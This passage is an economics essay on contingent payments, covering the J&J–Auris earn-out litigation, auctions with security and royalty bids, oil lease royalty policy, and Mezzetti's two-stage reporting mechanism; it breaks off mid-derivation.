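J&J closed the purchase on 1 April 2019. Within days, one of its executives had drafted a plan to compare iPlatform with Verb, an exercise J&J called Project Manhattan. Eight surgeons tried seven procedures on both robots, and most of the procedures were harder than the ones Auris had planned for its first milestone. iPlatform was a months-old first prototype, while Verb had been through years of revisions. Auris's managers believed that J&J would keep only one robot. They moved more than 80 people off the development plan to get iPlatform ready, and patched its software with shortcuts that they would have to undo later.

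Both robots completed all seven procedures, and J&J judged iPlatform the more promising one. It then decided to combine the two robots. More than 200 Verb employees joined the iPlatform team, and within a year every engineer in iPlatform's clinical engineering group had left. In September 2019, J&J forecast that combining the robots would delay the launch by a year.

Before approving the combination, Gorsky asked why J&J's financial models valued the two robots more highly apart than together. The finance chief said the combined figure still assumed J&J would pay every Auris milestone in full. Ashley McEvoy, who ran the medical devices business, then told Gorsky that the combined value improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment". Gorsky told the team to go ahead.

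J&J also wanted iPlatform's first clearance to be for gastric bypass, a complex operation that would help J&J sell more of its instruments. Moll asked to start with simpler procedures that the robot already did well, and J&J refused.

In August 2019 the FDA told J&J that new surgical robots could no longer use the 510(k) route but could instead use De Novo, a route for novel devices of low or moderate risk. J&J's regulatory staff expected no significant difference in timing. The trial judge put the delay for iPlatform at about 60 days, and Auris had left five months to spare before the first deadline. Even so, in April 2020 J&J cut its estimate of what it would owe on the milestones to zero, citing the FDA's decision, and recorded a gain of $983.6 million. It replaced the staff bonuses tied to the milestones with one for a broader clearance by the end of 2023, two years after the first deadline.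 J&J shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021 without submitting it for approval.

### The rulings

On 4 September 2024 Will found that J&J had broken the effort clause for all six milestones that iPlatform could meet. The closest J&J had to another priority device of the same kind was Velys, an orthopaedic robot. J&J had given the Velys team cash bonuses for fast clearance, let them start with a simple version and never made them compete or merge with another robot. J&J pointed out that it had spent over $2.25 billion on the Auris programme, but Will noted that this total included spending on Verb and legal fees, and that J&J had spent a third of it after abandoning iPlatform.

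J&J also argued that iPlatform would have failed anyway, because its arms collided, it overheated and its software was unstable. Will was sceptical. J&J had inspected the robot before buying it, had blamed only the FDA when it wrote off the milestones, and began searching its old files for technical faults after Fortis sued. iPlatform had also completed 40 laboratory procedures on cadavers between mid-2019 and early 2020. This evidence seems persuasive for the simple procedures but less so for the later milestones, since nobody can know how a prototype would have done in clinical trials it never reached.

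The shareholders did not win all of their claims. Will found that J&J's efforts on Monarch were flawed but reasonable. J&J had used up the time trying and failing to persuade the FDA that the catheter needed no new trial. The shareholders recovered money on that milestone only because Gorsky had misled them about it. Will also found that J&J had acted to avoid paying the sales milestones, but the shareholders could not prove that this was why sales fell short.

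To set the damages, Will multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by the chance, as estimated at signing, that it would be earned. That gave $300 million for the first milestone (75% of $400 million) and $600 million for the other five (80% of $750 million). With $60.9 million for the fraud, and interest, the award came to just over $1 billion.

J&J appealed, and on 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld almost all of the ruling. J&J had argued that the ten factors let it put profit and competition ahead of the milestones. LeGrow held that they let J&J choose between reasonable routes to the milestones, but not take steps that would predictably cause it to miss them. Otherwise the word "priority" would have had no effect. J&J also argued that the contract ruled out fraud claims over statements made outside it. The court disagreed, because J&J had agreed not to rely on such statements but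 Auris had not.

But the court took away the $300 million for the first milestone. Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, reports a final judgment of about $811 million on 26 January. The remaining damages total about $661 million, so most of the difference is presumably interest.

### The gap the court would not fill

The outcome of the dispute over the first milestone depended on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Delaware courts read this covenant into every contract. It bars each side from acting arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other of what it bargained for. Courts can use it to limit one side's discretionary power, or to supply a missing term when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated.

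Will used it in the second way. The contract had no term covering closure of the 510(k) route by the FDA. Both sides had assumed at signing that the route would stay open, and they had never discussed another. The purpose of the milestone was to get the robot approved, and De Novo would have achieved that at little extra cost. J&J therefore owed the same efforts toward De Novo clearance as it had toward 510(k) clearance.

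LeGrow found no gap in the contract. Each of the eight regulatory milestones named 510(k), although De Novo already existed. The effort clause mentioned "developments from the FDA", so the parties had considered that the regulator might change its mind. In late 2018 the FDA had told Auris that it was unclear whether 510(k) suited iPlatform, and had announced plans to tighten that route for novel devices. The court relied on several earlier cases, including one about a partnership agreement that barred a partner from competing in "Cellular Service". When the telecoms regulator later created a new kind of mobile licence, the court in that case refused to extend the ban to it.

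Will's account of what the parties expected is more convincing. The FDA's doubts in October 2018 concerned a lung scope that Auris then dropped from its application, and after the FDA's announcement Auris asked the agency again and was told that 510(k) would remain appropriate. But LeGrow's test is whether the parties could have anticipated the change, and Auris's question shows that it had anticipated that 510(k) might become unavailable.

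Economists call a contract incomplete when its terms do not settle what should happen in every circumstance. A few words would have filled the gap here, and LeGrow suggests "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway". J&J might have charged for them, since by its account De Novo applications succeed about half the time at best, against 84% to 86% for 510(k). A court that adds the words afterwards gives the sellers protection they may not have paid for. But without them, J&J avoided paying $300 million because of a change that would have delayed iPlatform by about two months. The strict rule works well when a risk is easy to name, but it is harsher when the possible surprises are numerous and remote, because writing a clause for each is impractical.

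LeGrow held that J&J still had to seek De Novo clearance for iPlatform as a step toward the later milestones. Once the FDA had cleared the robot by that route, J&J could have used it as its own comparison device and sought 510(k) clearance for the later procedures. Oddly, if J&J had obtained De Novo clearance, it would have owned an approved robot and owed nothing for the first approval.

### Why the buyer gains from a miss

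Most research on earn-outs focuses on whether the seller will keep working hard. In the Auris deal, the hidden action was mainly the buyer's. J&J controlled the budget, the staff and the choice of first procedure, and each missed milestone reduced what it had to pay.

In the example of the good firm and the bad one, suppose the buyer neglects a good firm, and its chance of hitting the target falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The owner now expects the 15.71 paid at closing plus half of the later 71.43, or 51.43 in all. Keeping the firm was worth 80 to the owner, so an owner who foresaw the neglect would have refused to sell.

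This can happen even if the buyer isn't malicious. Let *g* be how much more a hit is worth to the buyer than a miss, before it pays the earn-out *b*. Suppose some effort costs *e* and raises the chance of a hit by *d*. The buyer and owner together gain from the effort if *d* × *g* ≥ *e*, but the buyer must pay *b* after a hit, so the effort is worthwhile for the buyer only if *d* × (*g* − *b*) ≥ *e*. If *g* is 100, *b* is 71.43 and the effort raises the chance of a hit from 0.5 to 0.9, the two sides together gain 40 before the cost of the effort, while the buyer gains 0.4 × (100 − 71.43) = 11.43. If the effort costs 20, the buyer won't make it, and the two sides together are 20 worse off than if it had.

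A bigger earn-out makes this worse. If the owner expects neglect, and a bad firm's chance stays at 0.2, the two conditions for selling both firms become *a* + 0.5*b* = 80 and *a* + 0.2*b* = 30. The later payment must then be 166.67, and the owner must pay the buyer 3.33 at closing. But a hit is worth only 100 to the buyer, so a buyer who owes 166.67 for one prefers a miss even when effort is free.

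McEvoy's email to Gorsky follows the same logic. The combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones until J&J accounted for the earn-out payments it would no longer have to make. J&J seems more likely to have had several reasons to merge the programmes than to have bought Auris intending to cheat the Auris shareholders. It had capped its robotics budget before signing, had spent years on Verb and badly needed a robot to sell. A company out to save money on the earn-out alone would hardly have shelved its best robot. The earn-out, which should have been a reason against merging, seems to have become one more in favour.

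### What might have restrained the buyer, and at what cost

An effort clause deters neglect by making the buyer pay damages for it, so its effect depends on how often the owner can prove a breach. Suppose the buyer neglects the good firm, which then misses its target half the time. After a miss the owner sues, wins with chance *p*, and collects 0.9 × 71.43 = 64.29, the same sort of probability-weighted sum that Will awarded. Neglect saves the buyer 28.57 in expected earn-out payments and costs it 0.5 × *p* × 64.29 in expected damages. The damages fully offset the saving only if *p* is at least 0.89, even before counting legal fees.

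Fortis sued over Medtronic's purchase of Companion and lost. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *Earnouts*, Fortis failed to show that the buyer's primary purpose was to frustrate the milestones, and the court noted that Medtronic had treated Companion's products like its other assets. In a 2015 case about the buyer Qinetiq, which Will discusses, the contract barred the buyer from diverting revenue with the intent of reducing the earn-out. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the seller had to show that avoiding payment was at least part of the buyer's motive. Under clauses like these, a buyer can knowingly harm the earn-out if it acts for some other reason. Auris's shareholders had a stronger clause, since J&J could not even take the cost of the earn-out into account, and one email was strong evidence that it had.

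Sellers generally prefer a standard that measures the buyer against other companies, but then they have to find comparable ones. Will cites a case against Balt USA in which the judge dismissed the claim because the seller had not named any. Auris accepted J&J's own standards and was lucky that J&J had Velys as a comparison.

Such a clause has drawbacks for both sides. The Auris litigation lasted more than five years and involved 78 days of depositions and over 1.5 million documents. The clause also binds a buyer when changing plans would be wise. One J&J executive testified that, having spent $3.4 billion, the company expected to own Auris and make whatever decisions the wider business required. This was a reasonable expectation, but J&J had given up some of that freedom in the contract.

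Sellers can instead keep control until they reach the target. After the trial, Citeline's *J&J Versus Auris* predicted that "build-to-buy" deals, in which the owners run the company until a later sale, would probably replace earn-outs in medical devices. Under such a deal, the buyer can no longer avoid paying by hindering progress toward the target, but the sellers are again tempted to reach it at the expense of the product's commercial value. J&J's executives complained that the Auris team cared more about fast clearance than about making a product that would sell, and the milestones gave the team a strong incentive to do so.

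Separate control can also be expensive for the buyer. Before signing, J&J forecast that its robotics programmes would cost $3.17 billion from 2019 to 2022. It then cut the forecast to $2.30 billion, which McEvoy attributed to savings from combining the Verb and iPlatform teams. By J&J's estimate, running the two separately would have cost up to $870 million more over four years.

Another remedy is a fee the buyer owes if it changes the plan, for instance by closing the product line or merging it with another. Auris could have asked for one on any combination of iPlatform with Verb. A fee is much easier to enforce than an effort clause, since a court needs to establish only that the buyer made the change. The amount is hard to set, though, because the right fee depends on the firm's quality, which the buyer didn't know when it signed. In the example, the buyer expects to pay 64.29 later for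 a good firm, so a smaller fee would let it save money by shutting that firm down. But it expects to pay only 14.29 for a bad firm, so a fee of 64.29 would lead it to keep a bad firm running even when closing it would save up to 50.

The parties can also choose a measure that is hard to manipulate. Neither side controls the FDA, but J&J could still affect the milestones that depended on the FDA's decision, because it controlled whether to apply. It never applied. The sales milestones were better designed in this respect. J&J proposed counting Verb's sales along with those of Monarch and iPlatform, to reassure Auris that J&J would gain nothing by selling Verb instead.

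A measure that the buyer can't influence is usually less informative about the firm, so the later payment has to be larger. A broader measure can also reward the sellers for someone else's work. If the regulatory milestones had also counted the Verb robot, J&J would have saved no money by favouring it over iPlatform. But Auris's shareholders could then have been paid for Verb, which they had never owned, even if iPlatform had been a poor product.

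## Auctions paid in shares of future revenue

When several buyers want the same thing, they can compete over the deferred payment. Oil companies can bid a percentage of a field's future revenue, called a royalty, and rival acquirers can each offer a company's owner an earn-out. Each bidder knows better than the seller how much it could make from the prize.

Hansen's *Auctions with Contingent Payments* (1985) showed that a seller can expect to earn more from bids in shares of the proceeds than from bids in cash. *Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) explains the result with two bidders, Alice and Bob, competing for a project that costs the winner $1 million to carry out. Alice expects it to bring in $4 million and Bob expects $3 million. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best strategy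 is to bid the most they could pay without expecting a loss, because their own bid affects only whether they win, while the rival's bid sets the price.

Suppose Alice would earn $4 million in revenue from a project and Bob would earn $3 million, and the project would cost either of them $1 million. In a second-price auction with cash bids, Alice bids $3 million and Bob bids $2 million, so Alice wins and pays $2 million. If they instead bid shares of the revenue, Alice bids three quarters and Bob bids two thirds, the largest shares they can give up and still cover the cost. Alice wins again, but she pays two thirds of $4 million, or about $2.67 million.

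Bob's bid of two thirds would have cost him $2 million, the same as his cash bid. Paying that share costs Alice more because she earns more. Her profit, which is a rent, falls from $1 million to $0.33 million. The seller gets two thirds of her advantage over Bob, all of which she would keep in a cash auction. The contract for the good firm and the bad one relied on the same effect.

Both auctions satisfy individual rationality in expectation, but Alice can still lose money in either one. If the project brings in only $1 million, she loses $2 million under the cash auction and $0.67 million under the share auction.

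### Debt, shares and options

A share of revenue is one example of a security, meaning a claim on future income. Let *z* be the revenue and S(*z*) the part of it that goes to the seller. DeMarzo and colleagues call a security feasible if S(*z*) lies between 0 and *z*, and if neither S(*z*) nor the winner's part, *z* − S(*z*), ever falls as *z* rises. The first condition ensures that the winner never pays more than the project earns and the seller never pays the winner. Without the second, one side could gain by destroying revenue.

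The most important feasible securities here are debt, equity and call options. Debt gives the seller all revenue up to a fixed amount, equity gives the seller a fixed share of revenue, and a call option gives the seller all revenue above a fixed amount, called the strike price. In an auction with call options, bidders compete by offering a lower strike price, which leaves them less revenue.

Suppose the project can bring in either $0.5 million or $5.5 million. Bob puts the chance of the higher figure at 50% and Alice at 70%, so Bob still expects $3 million and Alice $4 million. Alice wins whichever kind of bid the seller asks for, and Bob's bid determines what she pays.

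| Kind of bid | Bob's highest bid | Expected cost to Bob | Expected cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Debt | Revenue up to $3.5 million | $2 million | $2.6 million |
| Equity | Two thirds of revenue | $2 million | $2.67 million |
| Call option | Revenue above $1.5 million | $2 million | $2.8 million |

All four bids cost Bob the same, so they differ only in how much more they cost Alice. She is more likely than Bob to earn high revenue, and a call option pays the seller only when revenue is high.

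DeMarzo and colleagues compare securities by their steepness. Let *v* be a bidder's expected profit before paying the seller. One security is steeper than another if, at any *v* where bidders would make the same average payment under both, the average payment under the first rises faster with *v*. Call options are the steepest feasible securities and debt is the flattest. Cash is flatter still, since the payment does not depend on *v*.

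Their main result is that steeper securities bring the seller more revenue. In a second-price auction the proof takes one step. Let the winner have type *v*₁ and the runner-up *v*₂, and let S be the runner-up's bid. The runner-up bids up to the point of zero profit, so ES(*v*₂) = *v*₂. The winner pays ES(*v*₁), which we can write as

*v*₂ + [ES(*v*₁) − ES(*v*₂)].

The choice of security affects only the bracketed term, which is the extra amount that the same bid costs a stronger bidder. A steeper security makes this amount larger.

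In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, the argument runs through the bidders' profits. Let U(*v*) be a bidder's expected profit and P(*v*) the chance of winning. When every bidder is bidding as well as possible,

U′(*v*) = P(*v*) × [1 − ES′(*v*)].

If a bidder's project has an extra dollar of expected profit, the bidder gains only if they win, and then keeps only the part the security leaves them. The weakest bidder makes nothing under any security. Wherever two securities would give a bidder the same profit, the expected payments are also the same, so the bidder's profit grows more slowly with *v* under the steeper one. Profit under the steeper security therefore never exceeds profit under the other. The strongest bidder wins in either case, so whatever the bidders lose goes to the seller.

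DeMarzo and colleagues also calculate the seller's revenue in an example with two bidders, a project cost of 100 and expected profits between 20 and 110. The better of the two projects is worth 80 on average. The seller receives 50 from cash bids, just over 50 from debt, 58.65 from equity and about 74.5 from call options. Debt raises little more than cash here because the winner can nearly always repay it in full.

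### The rules of the auction

A well-known theorem holds that first-price and second-price auctions with cash bids bring in the same revenue on average. DeMarzo and colleagues find that this remains true for equity but not for debt or call options. A bidder in a second-price auction does not know in advance which bid will set the price, and so in effect faces an average of several possible securities. An average of equity shares is itself an equity share, but an average of debts is steeper than a single debt. For example, an even mixture of debts of 50 and 100 pays the seller half of every dollar between 50 and 100. The second-price auction therefore earns the seller more when the bids are debts. Averaging call options makes them flatter, so the first-price auction earns more when the bids are call options.

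These differences are small. In the numerical example, the choice of auction changes revenue by 0.09 for debt and 0.04 for call options, while going from debt to call options adds about 24. A first-price auction with call options is best for the seller, and a first-price auction with debt is the worst with feasible securities. This ranking covers all auctions that treat bidders alike, give the project to the strongest bidder and charge only the winner.

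The seller's ability to keep to its own rules matters much more. Suppose it will consider any kind of bid and choose whichever it thinks is worth most. It expects an offer of two thirds of revenue to come from someone like Bob, so it values that offer at $2 million. The same offer would have an expected cost of $2.67 million for Alice, so she can save $0.67 million by bidding $2 million in cash, which the seller values equally. Every strong bidder reasons this way, so all the bids end up in cash.

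If the bidders have no cash, they offer debt. The argument is harder in this case because the seller must infer which kind of bidder made an unexpected offer. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the seller attributes such an offer to the kind of bidder with the most to gain from making it. Since debt is relatively cheap for strong bidders, the seller takes a switch from equity to debt as a sign of strength, and strong bidders switch. The seller then earns the revenue of a first-price auction in the flattest security available, the lowest of any of these auctions.

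They believe most real sales are informal in this way, including those of publishing rights, sports broadcasts and start-up companies. A seller would do better to accept only bids of one steep kind. But refusing other bids is hard, since a seller who asked for shares and then receives a slightly better cash offer has every reason to accept it.

The conclusion about informal sales depends on each bidder's value being personal to that bidder. But much of an oil field's value is the same for whoever drills it. A seller who has seen all the bids may then know more than any one bidder, and a bidder may prefer to offer a share as protection against overpaying. DeMarzo and colleagues leave that case open.

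Texas provides some evidence on formal rules. A 1919 law lets private surface owners negotiate oil and gas leases for the state on about three quarters of one class of state-owned mineral land, and keep half the proceeds. The state auctions leases on the rest. Covert and Sweeney (2019) compared auctioned and negotiated leases above newly discovered shale between 2005 and 2016, and found that up-front payments were 70% larger in the auctions. This supports the general case for formal sales but doesn't test the theory's explanation. Auctions may simply attract more bidders, and a landowner who keeps half the proceeds may have different aims from the state.

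### Paying the winner's costs

If a steep security is good for the seller, an even steeper one should be better. Crémer (1987), in a comment on *Auctions with Contingent Payments*, argued that the seller could take almost all the profit by paying the winner's costs. Suppose the seller of Alice and Bob's project keeps 99% of the revenue, reimburses 99% of the $1 million cost and auctions the remaining 1% of the revenue and cost. That stake is worth $30,000 to Alice and $20,000 to Bob, so Alice wins and pays $20,000. The seller collects $2.99 million and Alice makes $10,000. By auctioning a smaller stake, the seller could get as close as it liked to the full $3 million profit.

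DeMarzo and colleagues reply that the seller often cannot verify what the winner spends. Alice could take the $990,000 and not carry out the project, which would leave her with $970,000 after paying for the stake. Bob could do the same, and so could someone with no prospects. They prove that if every permitted bid includes reimbursement, all bidders make the highest bid allowed, nobody invests and the seller loses money. If the seller also permits bids without reimbursement, one of those wins.

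The reply is convincing for costs such as staff time or management attention, but less so for spending that a seller can inspect or pay for directly. Even then, Crémer's scheme may select the wrong winner, a point that DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2004) credit to William Samuelson in the working-paper version of *Bidding with Securities*.

### When the better project costs more

Samuelson's worry also applies to ordinary share auctions. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the project would cost every bidder the same. Che and Kim, in a comment on *Bidding with Securities*, show that the ranking of securities can reverse if better projects cost more. Such a link between quality and cost seems plausible in company takeovers, for example, since the buyer who can do most with a struggling firm may also have to invest the most in it.

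Suppose Alice would earn 4 at a cost of 2, and Bob would earn 3 at a cost of 1.2. Alice's profit would be 2 and Bob's 1.8, so in a cash auction Alice wins and pays Bob's bid of 1.8. In an equity auction, she can give up only half of her revenue without losing money, while Bob can give up 60%. Bob wins and pays half of his revenue, so the seller receives 1.5, which is 0.3 less than in the cash auction, and the less profitable project goes ahead.

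Call options do even worse. Alice needs to keep 2 to cover her cost, and Bob needs to keep only 1.2, so Bob always wins. He keeps the 2 that Alice asked for, and the seller gets 1.

The best security depends on the size of the cost gap. In the table below, only Alice's cost changes, and her project is the better one in every row.

| Alice's cost | Seller's revenue from cash | From equity | From call options |
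|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.8 (Alice wins) | 2.4 (Alice wins) | 2.8 (Alice wins) |
| 1.5 | 1.8 (Alice wins) | 2.4 (Alice wins) | 1.5 (Bob wins) |
| 2.0 | 1.8 (Alice wins) | 1.5 (Bob wins) | 1.0 (Bob wins) |

Bob wins the call-option auction when Alice's cost exceeds his own 1.2, but he wins the equity auction only when her cost exceeds 1.6. Che and Kim prove more generally that a steeper security is more likely to make the better bidders bid less. With equity, they bid less when better projects cost more per dollar of profit.

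A seller could not avoid this problem by picking the lowest share on offer instead of the highest, because Bob would then bid low too. Che and Kim argue that even a seller who chooses sensibly among the bids must leave the worst bidder with a rent, because that bidder can profitably copy any other bid.

A simple compromise is to fix a small royalty in advance and let the bidders compete in cash. In the last row of the table, where Alice's cost is 2, a 10% royalty leaves the project worth 1.6 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob. Alice wins and pays 1.5 in cash and 0.4 in royalties, so the seller receives 1.9, more than from any auction in that row. The seller's revenue rises with the royalty rate up to 20%. Above that rate, Bob wins and the seller receives less than with no royalty.

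### Royalties and the decision to drill

Public oil leases in the United States usually combine a fixed royalty with cash bids. Keeping the royalty moderate helps the auction find the right winner. It also limits a hidden-action problem, because a royalty weakens the winner's incentive to invest after the auction. In the first Alice and Bob example, Alice gave up two thirds of her revenue. If she could later spend $500,000 to bring in another $1 million, she would keep only $333,000 of it, so she wouldn't spend the money, although she and the seller together would gain $500,000.

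A steep security further weakens the winner's incentive to work. A call option gives the seller every dollar above the strike price, so the winner has no reason to earn any of those dollars. Call options therefore bring in the most revenue only if the winner would work just as hard without keeping any of that money. DeMarzo and colleagues note that the winner's ability to divert money from the project also limits how steep the security can be.

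A share of profit would distort the decision less, because the seller would bear the same fraction of the cost as it took of the revenue. But the seller would then have to monitor costs, a difficulty that also leads many buyers and sellers of companies to tie earn-outs to revenue rather than profit. Oil revenue is relatively easy to check. When there is no easily checked figure, the payment may have to depend on what the parties report about their own gains.

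*OCS Leasing and Auctions* (Cox, Isaac and Smith, 1983) discusses American offshore lease sales in which firms bid royalty rates or profit shares. The federal government had made little use of such sales by 1981. According to DeMarzo and colleagues, in several federal auctions where firms bid high royalty rates, the winners left the fields undeveloped because they would have kept too little of the revenue, and the government received almost nothing.

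An oil lease gives the winner the right to drill but no duty to do so. Suppose a well would cost 85 cents for every dollar of oil it produced. A firm that pays a 12.5% royalty keeps 87.5 cents of each dollar, so it drills. At a royalty of 16.67%, it keeps 83.3 cents, so it does not drill.

Those two rates are at issue in recent American policy. In 2022 Congress made 16.67% the minimum for new offshore leases and set the same rate for onshore ones. In July 2025 it lowered the minimum to 12.5% for both and capped the offshore rate at 16.67%. In *Interior advances energy dominance through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, the Bureau of Land Management estimates that the onshore change will lead to 225 extra leases in 2026 and an average of 160 wells on them over the following few years. In *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025*, the Bureau instructs staff to leave the rates on existing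 leases unchanged, so the government gives up no royalties on wells already drilled under them.

For offshore leases, the government has chosen the lowest royalty rate the law allows. The trade magazine JPT reports that it did so for the December 2025 Gulf sale to encourage firms to take part, and that deepwater leases had not carried so low a rate since 2007. *Big Beautiful Gulf 1 (BBG1) Oil & Gas Lease Sale*, the results page from BOEM, which ran the sale, lists $300 million in winning cash bids for 181 blocks of seabed. BOEM's *Big Beautiful Gulf 3 (BBG3) Oil & Gas Lease Sale* lists $83 million for 59 blocks in August 2026.

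Both sales drew little competition. The first drew 219 bids for its 181 blocks, so at least 143 blocks had only one bidder. The August sale drew 69 bids for 59 blocks, so at least 49 had only one. A lone bidder may not know it is alone, so it may still bid as if it had rivals. But when rivals are this scarce, firms have little reason to bid away their rents in cash, and the government has to rely more on royalties.

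The federal government already relies heavily on royalties from offshore leases. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Advances American Offshore Energy Dominance with First Lease Sale* reports offshore income for fiscal year 2024 of $6.5 billion in royalties, $372.5 million in cash bids and $122.8 million in rent. These figures do not show how the value of a single lease divides between cash and royalties, because the royalties come from leases sold over many years.

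### Letting bidders choose the mix

Louisiana has let firms bid on both the cash payment and the royalty at once. This could in principle help everyone, since competition might raise royalties on rich tracts and lower them on poor ones that would go undrilled at a high rate. Kong, Perrigne and Vuong (2022), in *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts*, studied 568 of the state's auctions between 1974 and 2003, most of which had only two bidders. The average royalty bid was 23% and the median cash bid was $712 an acre.

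The state never announced how it weighed the cash bid against the royalty. When one bid was higher on both, the state chose it 99% of the time. Otherwise it chose the higher cash bid about two thirds of the time and the higher royalty about one third. This let firms choose whichever mixture cost them least.

A firm that expects to find little oil loses little by offering a high royalty, and even less if its costs are so high that it may never drill. Such a firm can therefore win with a high percentage that will probably bring the state little money. The state sees the percentage but not the firm's expectations, which puts it in much the same position as the informal seller, who also lets bidders decide how to pay.

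Kong and colleagues used the bids to estimate each firm's expected oil output and costs, and simulated other auctions with the same firms. In their simulations, the state would have earned $103 more per acre, or about 4%, if it had fixed the royalty at 23% and taken bids only in cash. In one of their examples, a firm that bid a 25% royalty and $820 an acre in the actual auction would have bid $940 an acre at the fixed rate. Its actual bid gave the state $120 less in cash per acre but a higher royalty worth only $60 more, so the firm's choice of mixture cost the state $60 an acre.

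Letting the firms choose the royalty also did not lead to more drilling. The estimates imply that firms would develop 44% of the tracts, and they actually developed 42%. Kong and colleagues did not use drilling data to make the estimates, so this match is good evidence for their model. Many tracts were marginal, since the median estimated cost was about $21 a barrel and the average firm would have kept about $21.70 a barrel after the royalty.

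In the simulations, the state's revenue is highest at a fixed royalty of 34%, which yields $213 more per acre than the actual auctions. Royalty income alone peaks at 43%, after which the loss from undrilled tracts outweighs the gain from a larger share. Any fixed rate below 18%, including the 12.5% federal rate, would have raised less than the actual auctions did. But the simulations assume two bidders at every royalty rate, so they cannot show how many firms a 34% rate would drive away. The federal government chose its low rate mainly to attract bidders.

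The royalty rate that raises the most money for the state does not produce the most value for the state and the firms together. Kong and colleagues compared that rate with an auction that uses a published formula to score bids combining cash and royalty. The auction earned the state $146 an acre less, but it raised the chance of drilling from 41% to 45% and the total value of a lease by $210 an acre. The firms gained $356 an acre, which is the added value plus the amount the state lost.

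Longer leases would raise the state's revenue but reduce drilling. In Louisiana, a firm loses its lease if it doesn't develop the tract within three years. In the simulations, a six-year lease lowers the chance of drilling from 46% to 40% at a 23% royalty because firms can wait longer for a higher oil price, although some in the industry argue that more time would lead to more drilling. Firms would pay for the extra time, and the state's revenue would rise by about 16%.

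### Paying only for not using the prize

The threat of losing a lease pushes firms to drill, while a royalty discourages them. Ma and colleagues analyse the contingent second-price auction, which relies only on the first kind of incentive. It is designed for resources such as a shared laboratory machine that researchers always book in full but often leave idle. Each person bids a penalty. The highest bidder gets the slot and pays the second-highest bid only if they fail to use it.

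Suppose two research groups want the same slot on a machine. The first group's experiment is worth 1,000, but there is only a 10% chance that its samples will be ready. The second group's experiment is worth 100, and its samples have a 90% chance of being ready. In an ordinary second-price auction, the groups bid their expected values, 100 and 90. The first group wins, and there is a 90% chance that the machine will sit idle.

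In the contingent auction, each group's best strategy is to bid the largest penalty at which it would still expect to break even. The first group bids 111, since a 90% chance of paying 111 offsets its expected value of 100. The second group bids 900, so it wins, faces a penalty of 111 and uses the machine nine times in ten.

A royalty bid reduces the winner's rent because it costs a strong bidder more than a weak one. A penalty bid costs a reliable bidder less than an unreliable one, so it helps to identify the reliable bidder. The penalty also leads a winner who finds the slot slightly inconvenient on the day to use it anyway.

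But more use is not always better. The first group rarely succeeds but gains 100 on average, while the second succeeds often but gains only 90. The contingent auction therefore picks the wrong group unless using the machine also benefits others by more than 12.5. Ma and colleagues call this benefit *W*, and their preferred version therefore caps the penalty at *W*. Bidders willing to face the full penalty then also bid cash, which the winner pays whether or not they use the slot.

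If *W* is 10, the first group can afford 91 in cash on top of the penalty and the second group 89, so the first group wins, as it should. If *W* is 50, they can afford 55 and 85, so the second group wins. Ma and colleagues prove that this mechanism always does at least as well as the ordinary second-price auction, and that no other mechanism of the kind they study does better in every case.

They require only that bidders expect to gain by taking part. When *W* is 50, the second group pays 55 in cash and faces a penalty of 50. It expects to gain 30, but one time in ten it pays 105 for a slot it cannot use.

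## Settling payments after everyone has seen the result

An oil royalty can work because anyone can check how much oil a firm has sold. Many other results are known only to those who experience them. The buyer of a used machine learns how well it runs, and a hospital that sends its scans to outside doctors learns how useful their readings are, but neither has a figure that a court could easily confirm. In 2004 the economist Claudio Mezzetti proposed that people report what they know before a decision and later report what the decision turned out to be worth to them, with their payments depending on both reports.

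### Why paying at the time of the decision is not enough

When each person's private information concerns only their own gains, an older method produces the efficient decision, the one with the largest total value to everyone involved. A mediator asks each person what each option is worth to them, picks the option with the largest total, and pays each person the sum of the values the others reported for it. Each person then ends up with their own gain plus everyone else's reported gains, so they all want the mediator to find the largest total and have reason to report honestly. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed versions of this method between 1961 and 1973.

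The method fails when one person's information affects what other people gain, which economists call interdependent values. Suppose a factory owner knows how much profit another year would bring and how much the fumes would damage a neighbour's orchard. The neighbour won't know the damage until the harvest. With a profit of 50, the factory should run if the damage would be 20 but close if it would be 80. The older method would charge the owner for the damage, but the only estimate comes from the owner, who would report none.

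No other scheme that settles everything before the harvest does better. Both owners care only about the 50 and the mediator's payment, so an offer that persuades one to close also persuades the other. A payment of exactly 50 for closing would leave both indifferent, and they might then make the right choices, but that payment would be wrong for owners who stood to make 40 or 60.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a general version of this in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. If people's private information has several dimensions, truthful mechanisms reach efficient decisions only in exceptional cases. The proof assumes that people's information is statistically independent. It doesn't limit how much outside money the mediator can spend or require participation to be voluntary, so incentives alone cause the inefficiency.

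The intuition starts with a person who knows two numbers, each affecting the value of one of two options. The pairs of numbers that give the options equal total value form a curve. The person has to be indifferent everywhere on it, since a small step to either side should change the decision. But the pairs at which the person is actually indifferent form a different curve, which reflects only their own gains. Payments can shift that curve but cannot make it match the first, except by coincidence.

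Efficiency is easier to achieve when a person's information is a single number. The tie then occurs at a single value of that number, and the right difference between two payments can make the person indifferent there. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficiency is often possible here, although the participation constraint can still prevent it.

### Reporting twice

Mezzetti's mechanism adds a second round of reports:

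1. Each person reports their type.
2. The mediator takes the decision that would have the largest total value if the reports were true.
3. Each person experiences the decision and learns their own payoff from it.
4. Each person reports that payoff.
5. The mediator pays each person the sum of the payoffs that the others reported, less a charge.

Suppose two people have true types θ₁ and θ₂ and report types *r*₁ and *r*₂, which lead to the decision *x*(*r*₁, *r*₂). Person *i* gets a payoff *u*ᵢ(*x*, θ₁, θ₂) from decision *x* and later reports a payoff *v*ᵢ. The first person receives *v*₂ − *h*₁ and the second receives *v*₁ − *h*₂, where *h*ᵢ is the charge to person *i*.

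To see that honesty is an equilibrium, start from the last report. The first person's payment doesn't depend on *v*₁, so lying about it brings no gain. Now go back to the first report, and suppose the second person is honest throughout. A first person who reports *r*₁ ends up with

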